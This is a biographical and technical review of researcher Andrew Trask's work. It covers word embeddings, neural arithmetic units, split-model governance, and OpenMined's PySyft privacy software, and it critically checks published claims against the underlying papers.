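# Andrew Trask: career and research, from Digital Reasoning and Oxford to OpenMined and DeepMind

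## Career in outline and the language research at Digital Reasoning

Andrew Trask is a machine-learning researcher who founded and runs OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for computing on data its users cannot see. He studied mathematics and finance at Belmont University in Tennessee, finishing in 2014, and went to work for Digital Reasoning, a software company near Nashville, where he wrote two papers on language in 2015. Belmont University's *Mathematics, Finance Alumnus Receives Scholarship for Ph.D. Program at Oxford* reported that he would begin a funded doctorate in computer science in October 2016. The publisher's page for Trask's *Grokking Deep Learning* (2019) describes him as an Oxford doctoral student and a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenMined dates from the same years and had a community of more than 3,000 people, according to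 the notice for a London talk, Trask's *Building safe artificial intelligence with OpenMined* (2018). His main contribution to AI governance, a paper on "structured transparency", followed in 2020, according to *Andrew Trask* in the computer-science bibliography dblp. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists him as an affiliate on its page *Andrew Trask*, and OpenMined's *Andrew Trask* gives his title as creator and executive director.

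A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its parameters are the numbers in those steps that training adjusts until the outputs come close to known answers. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts, such as "pear" and "peach", so a program can calculate how similar their meanings are.

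Privacy-enhancing technologies let people compute on data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. Federated learning sends a model to where the data are held, trains it there and collects only the updates. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one contributor. Analysts usually stay within this limit by adding random noise, so that a count of patients comes out much the same whether or not it includes a given patient. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, three hospitals can learn their total number of cases without sharing their individual counts.

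### The company and the job

Trask's first research job, at Digital Reasoning, involved none of those privacy methods. According to Dillow's *Nothing to hide, everything to fear* (2014), Tim Estes founded the company in 2000 to build software that learns from experience. It won an Army intelligence contract in 2004 and took money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, in 2010. For years its only customer was the American national security apparatus. Its software, later sold as Synthesys, searched large volumes of disorganised text for connections between people, places and events. In 2012 the company began selling to banks, which used the same tools to search their employees' email and instant messages for signs of rogue trading and collusion.

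Synthesys judged messages by their context, whereas older compliance software searched for keywords, so good word embeddings would have been clearly useful to it. An early author biography from Manning, Trask's publisher, calls him the founding member of the company's machine learning lab and then its product manager for text and audio analytics, responsible for the plans for Synthesys. The biography doesn't date either job, but he graduated in 2014 and started at Oxford in October 2016, which leaves about two years for both. (A later notice, Belmont University's *Alumnus Trask Featured on Machine Learning and AI Podcast*, gives the graduation year as 2015.) The biography also says that Trask and a research partner beat the best published results in sentiment classification and part-of-speech tagging "within several months". This is hard to check because dblp lists no paper of his on either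 task from those years.

miltcapps (2022) reports in *One to Watch* that Smarsh, a firm in Portland, Oregon, bought Digital Reasoning in late 2020, and that the Digital Reasoning name was no longer in use by January 2022.

### Adding word order and spelling to embeddings

*Modeling Order in Neural Word Embeddings at Scale* (Trask, Gilmore and Russell, 2015) builds on word2vec, a widely used method for making embeddings that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. In one version of word2vec, a program slides a window along a text, hides the middle word and adds up the embeddings of its neighbours. From that sum, it estimates the probability that a given word belongs in the gap. Training pushes the probability towards 1 for the hidden word and towards 0 for words drawn at random. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, so the program learns the same thing about "spot"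 from "see spot run" as from "run spot see".

Trask and his colleagues' remedy was to split each word's embedding into pieces, one for each position the word can have relative to the gap. They called this a partitioned embedding neural network, or PENN. In their example, "am going" is a plausible phrase and "going am" is not, so "going" should give different evidence about the word before it and the word after it. A single embedding gives the same evidence in both directions. When the embedding is split in two, training adjusts only the piece that matches the position. The part of the network that makes the guess has matching pieces too. In one training style, which the paper calls a continuous list of words (CLOW), the program joins the neighbours' pieces end to end and guesses from all of them together. In the skip-gram style, it makes a separate guess from each position.

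A separate model represents spelling. The program first uses plain word2vec to learn a short embedding for every character, and vowels end up near other vowels and digits near other digits. It then spreads the characters of a word over a fixed number of slots, M, so that every word gets a vector of the same length. The character at index i in a word of length l (counting from 0) has its centre at s = M·i/l, and the program adds its embedding to each slot m with the weight (1 − |s − m|/M)². With ten slots and a five-letter word, for example, the third letter has its centre at slot 4, and its weight is 1 there, 0.81 in slots 3 and 5, and 0.36 in slot 0. Under this model the nearest neighbours of "general" are the misspellings "gneral" and "genral", whereas in an ordinary embedding they include "secretary" and "elections". Adding a new word takes almost no computation if the model has already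 learned its characters.

The test was a public set of 19,544 analogies. A program answers "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the nearest word. Some questions concern meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and others grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). Training used about 8 billion words of news, web text and Wikipedia. The best combination scored 85.8%, compared with 76.2% for the best word2vec model Trask and colleagues could tune and 75.0% for GloVe, a rival method from Stanford.

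Almost all of that gain is in grammar, where the score was 88.3% against 72.0% for word2vec. On meaning, it was 82.7% against 82.2%. Spelling also seems to have contributed more than word order. With 500 numbers per word, word2vec scored 76.1% overall, the order-aware model 76.5%, and the order-aware model with spelling added 80.9%. Adding spelling raised the score for turning adjectives into adverbs, which in English mostly means adding "-ly", from 35.1% to 94.6%. The score for past tenses fell from 73.4% to 47.6%, presumably because irregular verbs change their spelling in ways no pattern of letters predicts. Word order showed larger gains at 2,000 numbers per word (77.6% against 56.5%), but word2vec gets worse at that length, and according to the paper, a fair comparison should use each method's best settings.

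The result is a little less general than it looks, because the combined system left out the spelling model whenever a question was about meaning. It could do this because the benchmark already separates questions about meaning from the rest. Ordinary text is not sorted this way.

### The network with 160 billion parameters

The paper's other main result was a skip-gram network of 160 billion parameters, which Trask and colleagues trained overnight on three multi-core CPUs. They compared its size with that of an 11.2-billion-parameter network that Coates and colleagues had described in 2013. Digital Reasoning's press release, which the Los Alamos Daily Post printed as *Company Trains World's Largest Neural Network*, opened with the 160 billion figure and later gave 85.8% as the score of "Digital Reasoning's model". Readers could easily think that both figures described the same network. Futurism's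 *Biggest Neural Network Ever Pushes AI Deep Learning* credited the record-breaking network with the 85.8% accuracy.

The 85.8% score came from a combination of six order-aware models and the spelling model, which together used 7,820 numbers per word and 59 billion parameters. The 160-billion-parameter network was a separate one that gave each word 20,000 numbers. It overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere, and the paper gives no score for it. The paper attributes the overfitting to a shortage of training data, since 8 billion words with ten random wrong answers each make 80 billion training examples, fewer than the network's parameters. That may be right in this case, but it doesn't hold as a general rule, because many image classifiers of the period worked well with more parameters than training images.

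The smaller networks in the same paper suggest that size did little to raise scores. A skip-gram network with 40 billion parameters, helped by the spelling model, scored 75.3%, while word2vec scored 76.2% with 7.6 billion.

In the skip-gram style, the pieces of the network for different positions never interact. Each machine can therefore train its own pieces without communicating with the others, and joining them at the end gives exactly the same result as training them together. This helps explain how three processors could train so large a network in a night. It also means that the 160-billion-parameter network amounts to a row of smaller ones, which is partly why its parameter count is a poor measure of its power.

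Second, embeddings are a lookup table, whose size is the number of entries times the length of each entry. Dividing 160 billion parameters by 20,000 numbers per entry gives 8 million entries. The network keeps one table for words as context and another for words as answers, so the vocabulary was probably about 4 million words and phrases. A single training example uses very few of the parameters. In the 40-billion-parameter network, each piece held 250 numbers, and one example uses a piece for the context word, one for the right answer and one for each of ten wrong answers, or 3,000 numbers in total. Doubling the length of each entry doubles the parameter count but adds no new step of reasoning. In a network with many layers, by contrast, an input typically passes through most of the parameters, so a larger count usually means more computation on every input.

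Manning's early biography of Trask states that he trained "the world's largest artificial neural network", and the page for *Grokking Deep Learning* repeats the claim without a date. The claim seems fair if it refers to the number of trained weights in mid-2015. The press release lists two earlier record networks, one with 11.2 billion weights and one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 15 billion. Even the largest network that Trask and colleagues trained all together, with 16 billion, slightly exceeds both. Nothing in the paper supports the claim if it refers to what the network could do.

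Some accounts get other details wrong. The biography places the results in the "Journal of Machine Learning", but Trask and colleagues published them in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field. The proceedings then carried the initials of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which may explain the mistake. Belmont University's *Alumni Present Research at International Conference* says that the network performs "40 percent better" than any other program, but the 40% refers to the drop in error, from 23.8 points to 14.2. The same notice traces the design to ideas Trask developed as a student, while the press release credits Matthew Russell, the company's chief technology officer, "and his team", and does not mention Trask, the paper's first author.

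### sense2vec

Besides ignoring word order, word2vec ignored the fact that a word can have several meanings. In November 2015, Trask, Michalak and Liu proposed a simpler fix for this in *SENSE2VEC* than earlier researchers had found. The usual approach was to train embeddings, sort each word's contexts into clusters, relabel every occurrence of the word with its cluster number, and then train again. That is slow, and some versions provided no good way to choose among a word's embeddings when the word appeared in a new sentence.

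sense2vec begins with a tagger, a program that labels each word in a text with its part of speech. Each pair of word and label then becomes an entry of its own, with its own embedding, which starts out as random numbers. Training proceeds much as in word2vec, except that the program predicts a labelled word from labelled neighbours. To use the result on a new sentence, one runs the tagger again and looks up the matching entry. There is no clustering and only one round of training.

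For example, with one embedding per word, the nearest neighbours of "apple" in the training text were "iphone", "ipad" and "microsoft", none of them related to the fruit. After labelling, "apple" as a common noun was closest to "apples", "pear" and "peach", and "apple" as a proper noun was closest to "microsoft", "iphone" and "ipad". But the method can separate two senses of a word only if their labels differ. The bank of a river and a bank that lends money are both common nouns, so they still share an embedding, and the five neighbours that the paper lists for the noun "bank" all relate to finance.

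Trask and colleagues tried other labels too. Labels for people and places separated Washington the general from Washington the city. In a collection of film reviews, they marked each adjective as positive or negative according to the review it came from, and reported that the embeddings captured sarcasm. The evidence for that is thin. "Bad" in positive reviews was close to "good", "wrong" and "funny", which could reflect sarcasm or just that people who like a film still use the word "bad".

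The quantitative test was dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence each other word depends on. The score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the correct word. For each of six languages, the paper compares two parsers, one with ordinary order-aware embeddings and one with embeddings split by part of speech, both trained on Wikipedia with identical settings. The last column below gives the fall in error as a share of the error with ordinary embeddings.

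| Language | Ordinary embeddings | sense2vec | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 90.39 | 90.86 | 4.9% |
| English | 83.88 | 85.93 | 12.7% |
| French | 70.53 | 72.16 | 5.5% |
| German | 60.54 | 64.43 | 9.9% |
| Italian | 85.45 | 86.18 | 5.0% |
| Swedish | 82.51 | 84.60 | 11.9% |
| Mean | 78.88 | 80.69 | 8.3% |

In English, accuracy rises by 2.05 points, so the error falls from 16.12 to 14.07 points, a reduction of 12.7%. The paper gives 14.54%, apparently because it divides by the new error instead of the old one. The same calculation raises its six-language mean for these scores to 9.23%. The abstract claims an average reduction "greater than 8%". That still holds for these scores when the change is divided by the old error, but not quite for the paper's other two sets of scores, where the mean reductions are about 7.8% and 8.0%.

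The gain is modest, but it appears in all six languages. Both parsers also received correct, human-checked parts of speech as a separate input, so Trask and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from cleaner embeddings, not from extra grammatical information. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the gain would remain in ordinary use, where the labels come from a tagger that makes mistakes.

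The manuscript by Trask and colleagues is headed "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2016" (the International Conference on Learning Representations). As of March 2025, dblp listed the paper only as an arXiv preprint, so it probably never appeared at a conference or in a journal.

It found users anyway. Explosion, the company behind the open-source language library spaCy, had wanted to try the same idea for some time, and Explosion's *Sense2vec with spaCy and Gensim* says the experiments made its developers "easy to convince". In 2016 they trained a version on a year of Reddit comments and also merged names and noun phrases into single entries. In their vectors, "multiplayer game" was fairly similar to "game" (0.54), while "fair game" was hardly similar (0.03).

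Explosion returned to sense2vec using comments from 2019. In its post *sense2vec reloaded*, a developer gives the program four fashion brands, accepts or rejects the similar terms it suggests, and has a list of 100 brands after about ten minutes. The post then describes a brand recogniser with 82.1% accuracy. The sense2vec word list sped up the labelling of examples, but other pretrained components contributed more to the accuracy.

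### Teaching

During these years Trask wrote for beginners on his blog, "i am trask". A post from July 2015 builds a neural network in eleven lines of Python. *My First Neural Network, Part 1* (2019) reproduces the code with slight changes, and its network has three parameters and learns from four examples. University teachers soon began using the posts. *Long Short-Term Memory*, a set of course slides from January 2016 (Fujimoto, 2016), cites one on networks that read sequences, and Cavar (2018) adapted the eleven-line post for a course at Indiana University. Trask also co-wrote the deep learning curriculum of Udacity, an online school, and taught on its course. His book *Grokking Deep Learning*, which Manning published in January 2019, requires only school mathematics and some programming. Readers build networks without a deep learning framework, and the topics include federated learning.

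## Doctoral research at Oxford and work at DeepMind

Trask was due to start his doctorate at Oxford in October 2016, Belmont University reported. The Oxford-DeepMind Graduate Scholarship funded it, according to an author's note on the German bookseller Hugendubel's site. The University of Oxford's *Full funding for up to 15 doctoral students* (2016) describes such awards for students entering a year after Trask's planned start, with three years of fees and a stipend of at least £14,296 a year. If he started as planned and had the same terms, his funding would have ended in autumn 2019.

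His supervisor may have been Phil Blunsom, a co-author of his main paper from these years. This is a guess, because Blunsom's university page, *Phil Blunsom*, doesn't mention Trask. According to the page, Blunsom has worked at Oxford since 2009 and led DeepMind's language research group from 2014 to 2021. The bookseller's note describes Trask's doctoral topic as deep learning for human language. By October 2018, an O'Reilly conference biography described it as new techniques for AI safety.

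Trask seems not to have finished his DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. A profile from late November 2026 calls him a "dphil candidate (abd)", meaning he has done everything but the dissertation. An undated page from Speakers Associates, an agency that books speakers, also calls him a PhD candidate.

The DeepMind post is harder to date. He held it by 2018, when *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) listed him at both DeepMind and Oxford, with a Google email address. *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (Chen, Assael and colleagues, September 2018), with Trask as ninth of fourteen authors, showed how to adapt a speech model to a new speaker's voice with a few minutes of recordings. The latest dated evidence of the post is from April 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) listed him at Google DeepMind and as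 first author of the privacy chapter.

Simon & Schuster's *Andrew W. Trask* page gives his title at DeepMind as research scientist, while his GitHub profile and the Centre for the Governance of AI's page give it as senior research scientist. None of these pages has a date that would show whether he still holds the post. OpenMined's page lists only his role at OpenMined, but this is weak evidence that he has left DeepMind, because his O'Reilly biography of October 2018 also omitted DeepMind when his papers already carried its name.

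### Neural Arithmetic Logic Units

Trask's main paper from this period starts with neural networks failing at a very easy task, which is to return a number unchanged. Trask and colleagues trained small networks, each with three hidden layers of eight units, to do this for numbers between −5 and 5. They then tested the networks on numbers between −20 and 20, averaging the error over 100 networks for each type of unit. The error rose steeply on both sides of the training range.

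The cause is the fixed curve that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Without such curves, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The tanh curve, for example, always stays between −1 and 1. If the last step of a network adds up eight such values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, its output can't exceed a certain limit, whatever the input. Curves that can become nearly straight gave smaller errors. Some of these networks could in principle copy any number exactly, but training didn't find the right parameters, presumably because a curve that fits only between −5 and 5 does just as well on the training examples.

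Their first remedy was the neural accumulator, or NAC. It drops the curve and limits what the weights can be. Its output is a = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of weights:

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

Ŵ and M̂ are trainable parameters, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Every weight therefore lies between −1 and 1, and the flat ends of the two curves are meant to draw it towards −1, 0 or 1. With inputs 3 and 5, weights of 1 and 1 give the sum, 8, and weights of 1 and −1 give the difference, −2. The same weights also work for 3,000 and 5,000, so the accumulator can extrapolate, giving correct answers for inputs outside the training range. However, the weights only approach whole numbers. If the trained parameters are all 5, each weight is about 0.993 and the sum is about 7.95.

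To multiply, Trask and colleagues used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. The logarithms of 3 and 5 are about 1.099 and 1.609. With weights of 1 and 1, they add up to 2.708, and the exponential of that is 15. Weights of 1 and −1 give 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. A weight of one half on a single input gives its square root. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so −3 times 5 also comes out as 15.

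The full neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, computes both results from the same weights and mixes them with a gate, g:

y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m, where g = σ(Gx)

G is another table of trainable parameters. With inputs 3 and 5 and weights of 1 and 1, the unit returns the sum, 8, when the gate is at 1 and the product, 15, when it is at 0. At 0.5 it returns 11.5, which is neither. Training therefore has to find the right weights and also move the gate to 1 or 0, whichever the task requires.

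### What the experiments found

In the basic test, a network received a list of random numbers. The correct answer was the result of applying an operation to p and q, the sums of two parts of the list, but the network was trained only on the lists and the answers. It received the whole list at once in one version of the test and one number at a time in the other. The table gives the errors on numbers outside the training range, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. The LSTM is a standard network for sequences.

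| Operation | Ordinary network, whole list | Linear layer, whole list | NALU, whole list | LSTM, one at a time | NALU, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + q | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| p − q | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| p × q | 10.1 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| p ÷ q | 37.2 | 52.3 | 0.7 | 95.6 | over 999 |
| p² | 47.0 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| √p | 10.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |

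NALU's error is close to zero in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is division with numbers arriving one at a time, where NALU did far worse than an untrained network. Trask and colleagues explain that the unit can hold numbers very close to zero, and that dividing by such a number magnifies small errors. For example, 3 ÷ 0.01 is 300, but 3 ÷ 0.02 is 150. A plain linear layer does equally well at adding and subtracting whole lists, so NALU's advance on whole lists is in multiplication, division and powers.

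In another experiment, Trask and colleagues trained networks to add up ten handwritten digits from images, then tested them on sequences of 1,000, whose sum is usually around 4,500. The LSTM was off by 8,812 on average, NALU by 249 and the simpler accumulator by 57. The accumulator probably did best because the task needs only addition and its design has no gate that could be set wrongly. The team also substituted their own layer for the last layer of a leading network for counting objects in images, and reported beating the original network by an error margin of 54%.

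The most striking result came from converting number words into numbers, such as "five hundred and fifteen" into 515. The training set had only 169 examples, and the test set had 631. An LSTM with an ordinary final layer learned the training examples almost perfectly but was off by an average of 29.4 on the test set. With NALU as the final layer, the average test error was 0.41. The network's running estimates for "seven hundred and two" suggest how it did this. They went from 6.98 to 699.9, 701.3 and then 702.2 as it processed the phrase. All the training and test numbers were between 0 and 1,000, so the experiment tests whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar words, not larger numbers.

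### How often training succeeds

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, measured how often a fresh training run reaches a low error, which a table of errors doesn't show. They used one small multiplication task with four inputs, where the correct answer was (x₁ + x₂) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), and trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. A run succeeded only if its error outside the training range was below that of a network with weights within 0.00001 of the perfect ones. NALU succeeded in 26% of runs, and their own multiplication unit in 94%. Successful runs took a median of 70,000 training steps with NALU and 14,000 with their unit.

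The logarithm trick causes part of the problem because it allows division. An input of 0.001 gives 0.001 with a weight of 1, but 1,000 with a weight of −1. Values inside a network usually start out centred on zero, so small changes in the weights can make the output very large, even when the task involves no division. NALU's weights are also equally likely to start out positive or negative, and Madsen and Johansen show that this makes the average initial training signal for M̂ zero.

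The gate was also unreliable. Both halves of the unit made progress early in training, and the gate then settled on one of them almost at random. If it settles on the wrong half, the right one stops receiving any training signal, so the mistake is hard to undo. The problem gets worse quickly as layers get larger. If each gate independently has a 50% chance of settling on the right half, a layer with ten outputs gets all ten right in about one in a thousand runs.

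Madsen and Johansen's multiplication unit doesn't use logarithms. For two inputs it computes (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) · (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂), with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes an input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Inputs of 3 and 5 give 15 with weights of 1 and 1, and 3 with weights of 1 and 0. The unit keeps the signs of negative inputs when it multiplies them, but it can't divide.

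The comparison somewhat favors the new unit, because Madsen and Johansen fixed the arrangement in advance, with an addition layer followed by a multiplication layer, whereas NALU had to learn which operation to use. But the gate can't fully explain NALU's worse results, because its multiplying half, tested without a gate, succeeded in only 13% of runs. Madsen and Johansen left the gating problem for future work. The accumulator did better in their tests, learning addition and subtraction in essentially every run of a larger task, though more slowly than their replacement for it.

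Other researchers continued to repair and replace the design. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) proposes a new arithmetic layer. It also describes iNALU, an earlier repair that uses separate weights for adding and multiplying, handles minus signs correctly and restarts from new random weights when training stalls. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) cites Madsen and Johansen's paper alongside work on arithmetic in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

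Researchers still use extrapolation in arithmetic to test new kinds of network, but they often represent the numbers differently. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) uses addition problems of varying length, written as strings of digits, and its best model averaged 87.2% accuracy on the extrapolation test. NALU treats a number as a single quantity, so its method doesn't carry over directly to digits in a text, which may be one reason it has remained a specialist tool.

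### Splitting a model between owners

Trask's other substantial DeepMind paper, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), on which he was third author, is about how several parties can share control of one network. The goal was to require every party's consent each time anyone trains or uses the model. Cryptography can already enforce this, through either secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But each multiplication took more than 24 times as much computation with the first method and more than 1,000 times as much with the second, which ruled out training large networks.

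Their less demanding alternative was to give each party a different part of the network. In the paper's example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answers and calculates how the parameters should change. He then sends Alice the information she needs to adjust her layer. Neither can run the complete network alone, and the main overhead is sending the messages.

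The weakness is that Bob could fill the gap with random numbers and retrain. Martic and colleagues call this the problem of model completion. They assumed a strong attacker, who has all the training data and everything else except the missing parameters, and measured how much work the attacker would need to do:

hardness = training steps needed to rebuild ÷ training steps needed originally

Both counts are of the steps needed to reach the same performance, and the definition assumes the fastest available method of rebuilding. If a network originally took 100,000 steps to train and the attacker needs 40,000 to rebuild it, the hardness is 0.4. The hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train a new network from scratch. Splitting therefore offers little protection against anyone who has the data and can afford a full training run.

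To estimate the hardness, Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers and three kinds of game-playing agent, reset one part of each network to random values and trained it again. Both image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover their full performance. Partial recovery often took much less training, especially for ResNet50, the more modern of the two.

The number of missing parameters made little difference to how hard a model was to rebuild. A wider and a narrower version of one classifier differed about tenfold in parameters but were almost equally hard to rebuild. The kind of task mattered more. Game-playing agents were harder to rebuild than image classifiers, probably because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and so can't collect useful experience to learn from. Rebuilding became much easier when the attacker also had records of the trained agent's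 recent moves, so a party that wants to protect a split agent should guard those records as well as the parameters.

The 40% figure is an upper bound, since the researchers tried only four ways of retraining and thought much faster ones probably exist. It may also depend heavily on the timetable they chose, because image classifiers typically improve sharply when the training program reduces the size of its adjustments. For ResNet50, the last reduction came after 45,000 batches of images in the original training and after 20,000 in the retraining, a ratio of 44%. An attacker who made the reduction earlier might well have recovered the performance with less retraining. Martic and colleagues note that a real attacker might also have saved the numbers that the other party sent during training, or might slip in training data of their own.

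They concluded that splitting could be promising where training is very expensive, but few researchers seem to have taken it up for shared governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is relatively little work on this and calls for more proofs of concept. It also points to a similar technique, SplitNN, whose developers divide a network mainly to keep data private.

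## OpenMined and its software for data that stay with their owners

Trask started OpenMined during his doctorate, probably in 2017. IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, an undated interview, mentions that he had blogged earlier the same year about training a neural network under homomorphic encryption, and his posts on that subject date from 2017. At the time, OpenMined planned a "Gradient Marketplace", where people would train an encrypted model on their own data and sell the gradients, which are the adjustments to the model's parameters that would make it fit their data better. A blockchain, a shared database with no central owner, would record ownership and payments. Trask hoped this would give people something like a universal basic income. He expected persuading consumers to gather their data in one place to be a bigger hurdle than the technology.

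OpenMined's current mission does not include the marketplace. OpenMined's *Building the public network for non-public information* is about ways for outsiders to get answers from data held in hospitals, research labs and private devices without getting a copy. Google gave a similar motive in a marketing case study from the Covid period, writing that Trask founded OpenMined because he wanted researchers to have all the world's cancer data "at the click of a button" while patients kept their privacy.

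### Funding, leadership and size

For years OpenMined was an online community that relied on another charity to hold its money. The Sloan Foundation (2021) gave $648,000 for two years of operating costs to the Open Collective Foundation, with Trask as the named investigator. Open Collective's *OpenMined* page shows total income of about $3.87 million. After Sloan, the largest donors were Georgetown University ($549,600), Microsoft ($500,000) and Twitter ($498,960). Two parts of Meta gave $600,000 between them, and BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $300,000. Microsoft, Twitter and Meta together supplied about 41% of the total. OpenMined wants outsiders to be able to audit companies like these, so its own descriptions of such audits deserve some caution.

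The OpenMined Foundation, a US 501(c)(3) charity, dates from 2024. Its first tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows revenue of $6.1 million and spending of $2.4 million. Some of that revenue was probably money OpenMined already had. Open Collective lists a "final disbursement" of $3.13 million, apparently to the new foundation, which would be about half of the foundation's 2024 revenue if it arrived that year. The foundation had one employee and spent $2.04 million on contractors. The return lists Trask as president and executive director, working 40 hours a week, with no reportable pay from the foundation.

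OpenMined's community had more than 3,000 people in 2018. Later figures are over 5,000 (the Centre for the Governance of AI), over 7,000 (TWIML's *Secure and Private Deep Learning with Pysyft*), 9,500 (Google) and nearly 12,000 (Sloan, in 2021). The figure from TWIML, a machine-learning podcast, is for members on Slack, a chat service. Anyone can join a chat group and never return, so the totals measure interest in the subject much better than work done. Far fewer people wrote the software. The 2018 paper on PySyft, OpenMined's main program, thanks 117 contributors.

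### Pointers and secret shares

PySyft began as an extension of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) explained how PySyft lets a program work with numbers on another machine. PyTorch keeps numbers in tables called tensors. When a program sends a tensor to a remote machine, PySyft leaves a pointer in its place. The pointer contains only the machine's name and the tensor's location there, not the tensor's data.

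The program can then treat the pointer as if it were the tensor. When the program adds two pointers, PySyft sends the instruction to the remote machine, which adds the actual numbers, keeps the result and returns a new pointer. The remote machine sends back the numbers only when the program calls the "get" command. The 2018 paper describes no step at which the data's owner could refuse that command.

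Pointers don't help when no single machine should have access to the numbers, so PySyft used secret sharing, a form of secure multi-party computation. Suppose one hospital has 12 cases of a disease and another has 30, and they want two computers to calculate the total without revealing the separate counts to either computer. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 112 becomes 12. The first hospital picks a random number, 71, and finds the number that brings the sum to 12, which is 41. It sends one of these shares to each computer. The second hospital splits 30 into 58 and 72 in the same way.

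| | Computer A | Computer B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 71 | 41 | 12 |
| Second hospital | 58 | 72 | 30 |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 42 |

Each computer adds its own column, and only the two totals, 29 and 13, are combined at the end. Computer A's share of 71 reveals nothing about the first hospital's count, because a random share is equally likely to be 71 whatever the count is. The protection fails if the two computers compare their columns.

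Multiplication takes more work. To multiply 12 by 3, the computers first need shares of two random numbers that neither of them knows, say 5 and 8, and shares of their product, 40. They then reveal two differences, 12 − 5 = 7 and 3 − 8 = −5, which disclose nothing because the numbers subtracted are random and secret. The answer follows from

12 × 3 = 40 + (7 × 8) + (−5 × 5) + (7 × −5) = 36

Every secret number on the right is either by itself or multiplied by a number that both computers know, so each computer can calculate the sum using its own shares. But each multiplication needs a new set of random numbers and an exchange of messages, and a neural network may need millions of multiplications to produce a single answer.

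Secret sharing also works only on whole numbers, so PySyft stored 3.14 as 314 and recorded where the decimal point belonged. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledged that their version couldn't detect a participant who cheated by sending false shares.

### Speed and accuracy in 2018

The paper's tests used two small public datasets, one of Boston house prices and one of 768 patients, some with diabetes. Ten passes through the housing data took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft, 46 times as long. That test simulated the remote machines on one computer, so the delay came from PySyft's own bookkeeping. The paper gives no training time for secret sharing, which would presumably have been even slower.

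To provide differential privacy, the remote machine limited the size of each gradient and added random noise before sending it. Lower values of a number called ε (epsilon) mean more noise and stronger privacy.

| ε | Error on house prices (lower is better) | Accuracy on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

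About 65% of the patients in the diabetes dataset did not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 65% of the time. At the two strongest privacy settings, the trained network did slightly worse than that. The same settings would probably reduce accuracy less on a large dataset, because noise does the most harm when there are few people in the data, and 768 patients is very few for training a neural network.

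*Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), a review by the developers of a competing framework, described PySyft as "quite complex to use" and suited to advanced users. It also found that PySyft provided no differential privacy mechanism as of May 2020. Ryffel and colleagues had implemented one for their paper, but perhaps that code never became a supported part of the library.

### From commands to requests

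*Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021), with Trask as last author, described a version of the software in which the researcher still works through pointers, but every result goes into a store that the data's owner controls. The researcher has to request each result, and the owner approves or denies the request by hand or sets a policy that does so automatically. The main reason for this design was that nobody can guarantee the destruction of data once a copy exists. The paper cites DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance images of ordinary people that remained in circulation after its withdrawal.

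Hall and colleagues also tried to make encryption more efficient by combining it with the kind of model splitting Trask had worked on at DeepMind. In their test, one party had an image of a handwritten digit and the other had a network that could classify it. The owner of the image ran the first layers of the network unencrypted on their own machine, then encrypted the resulting numbers and sent them to the other party. The other party ran the remaining layers on the encrypted numbers and returned an encrypted answer that only the owner of the image could read.

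Giving the image's owner more of the network's layers reduced the encrypted computation from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds and roughly halved the size of the message. It also made the network easier to steal. The method therefore saves time only if the model's owner is willing to reveal part of the model, and many companies want to protect their models.

In more recent versions of PySyft, the researcher submits a whole program for approval. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), each dataset comes with mock data that have the same structure as the real data but contain no real records. The researcher writes and tests the analysis on the mock data, then sends it to the owner as a fixed "code request". If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data, and the researcher collects the result.

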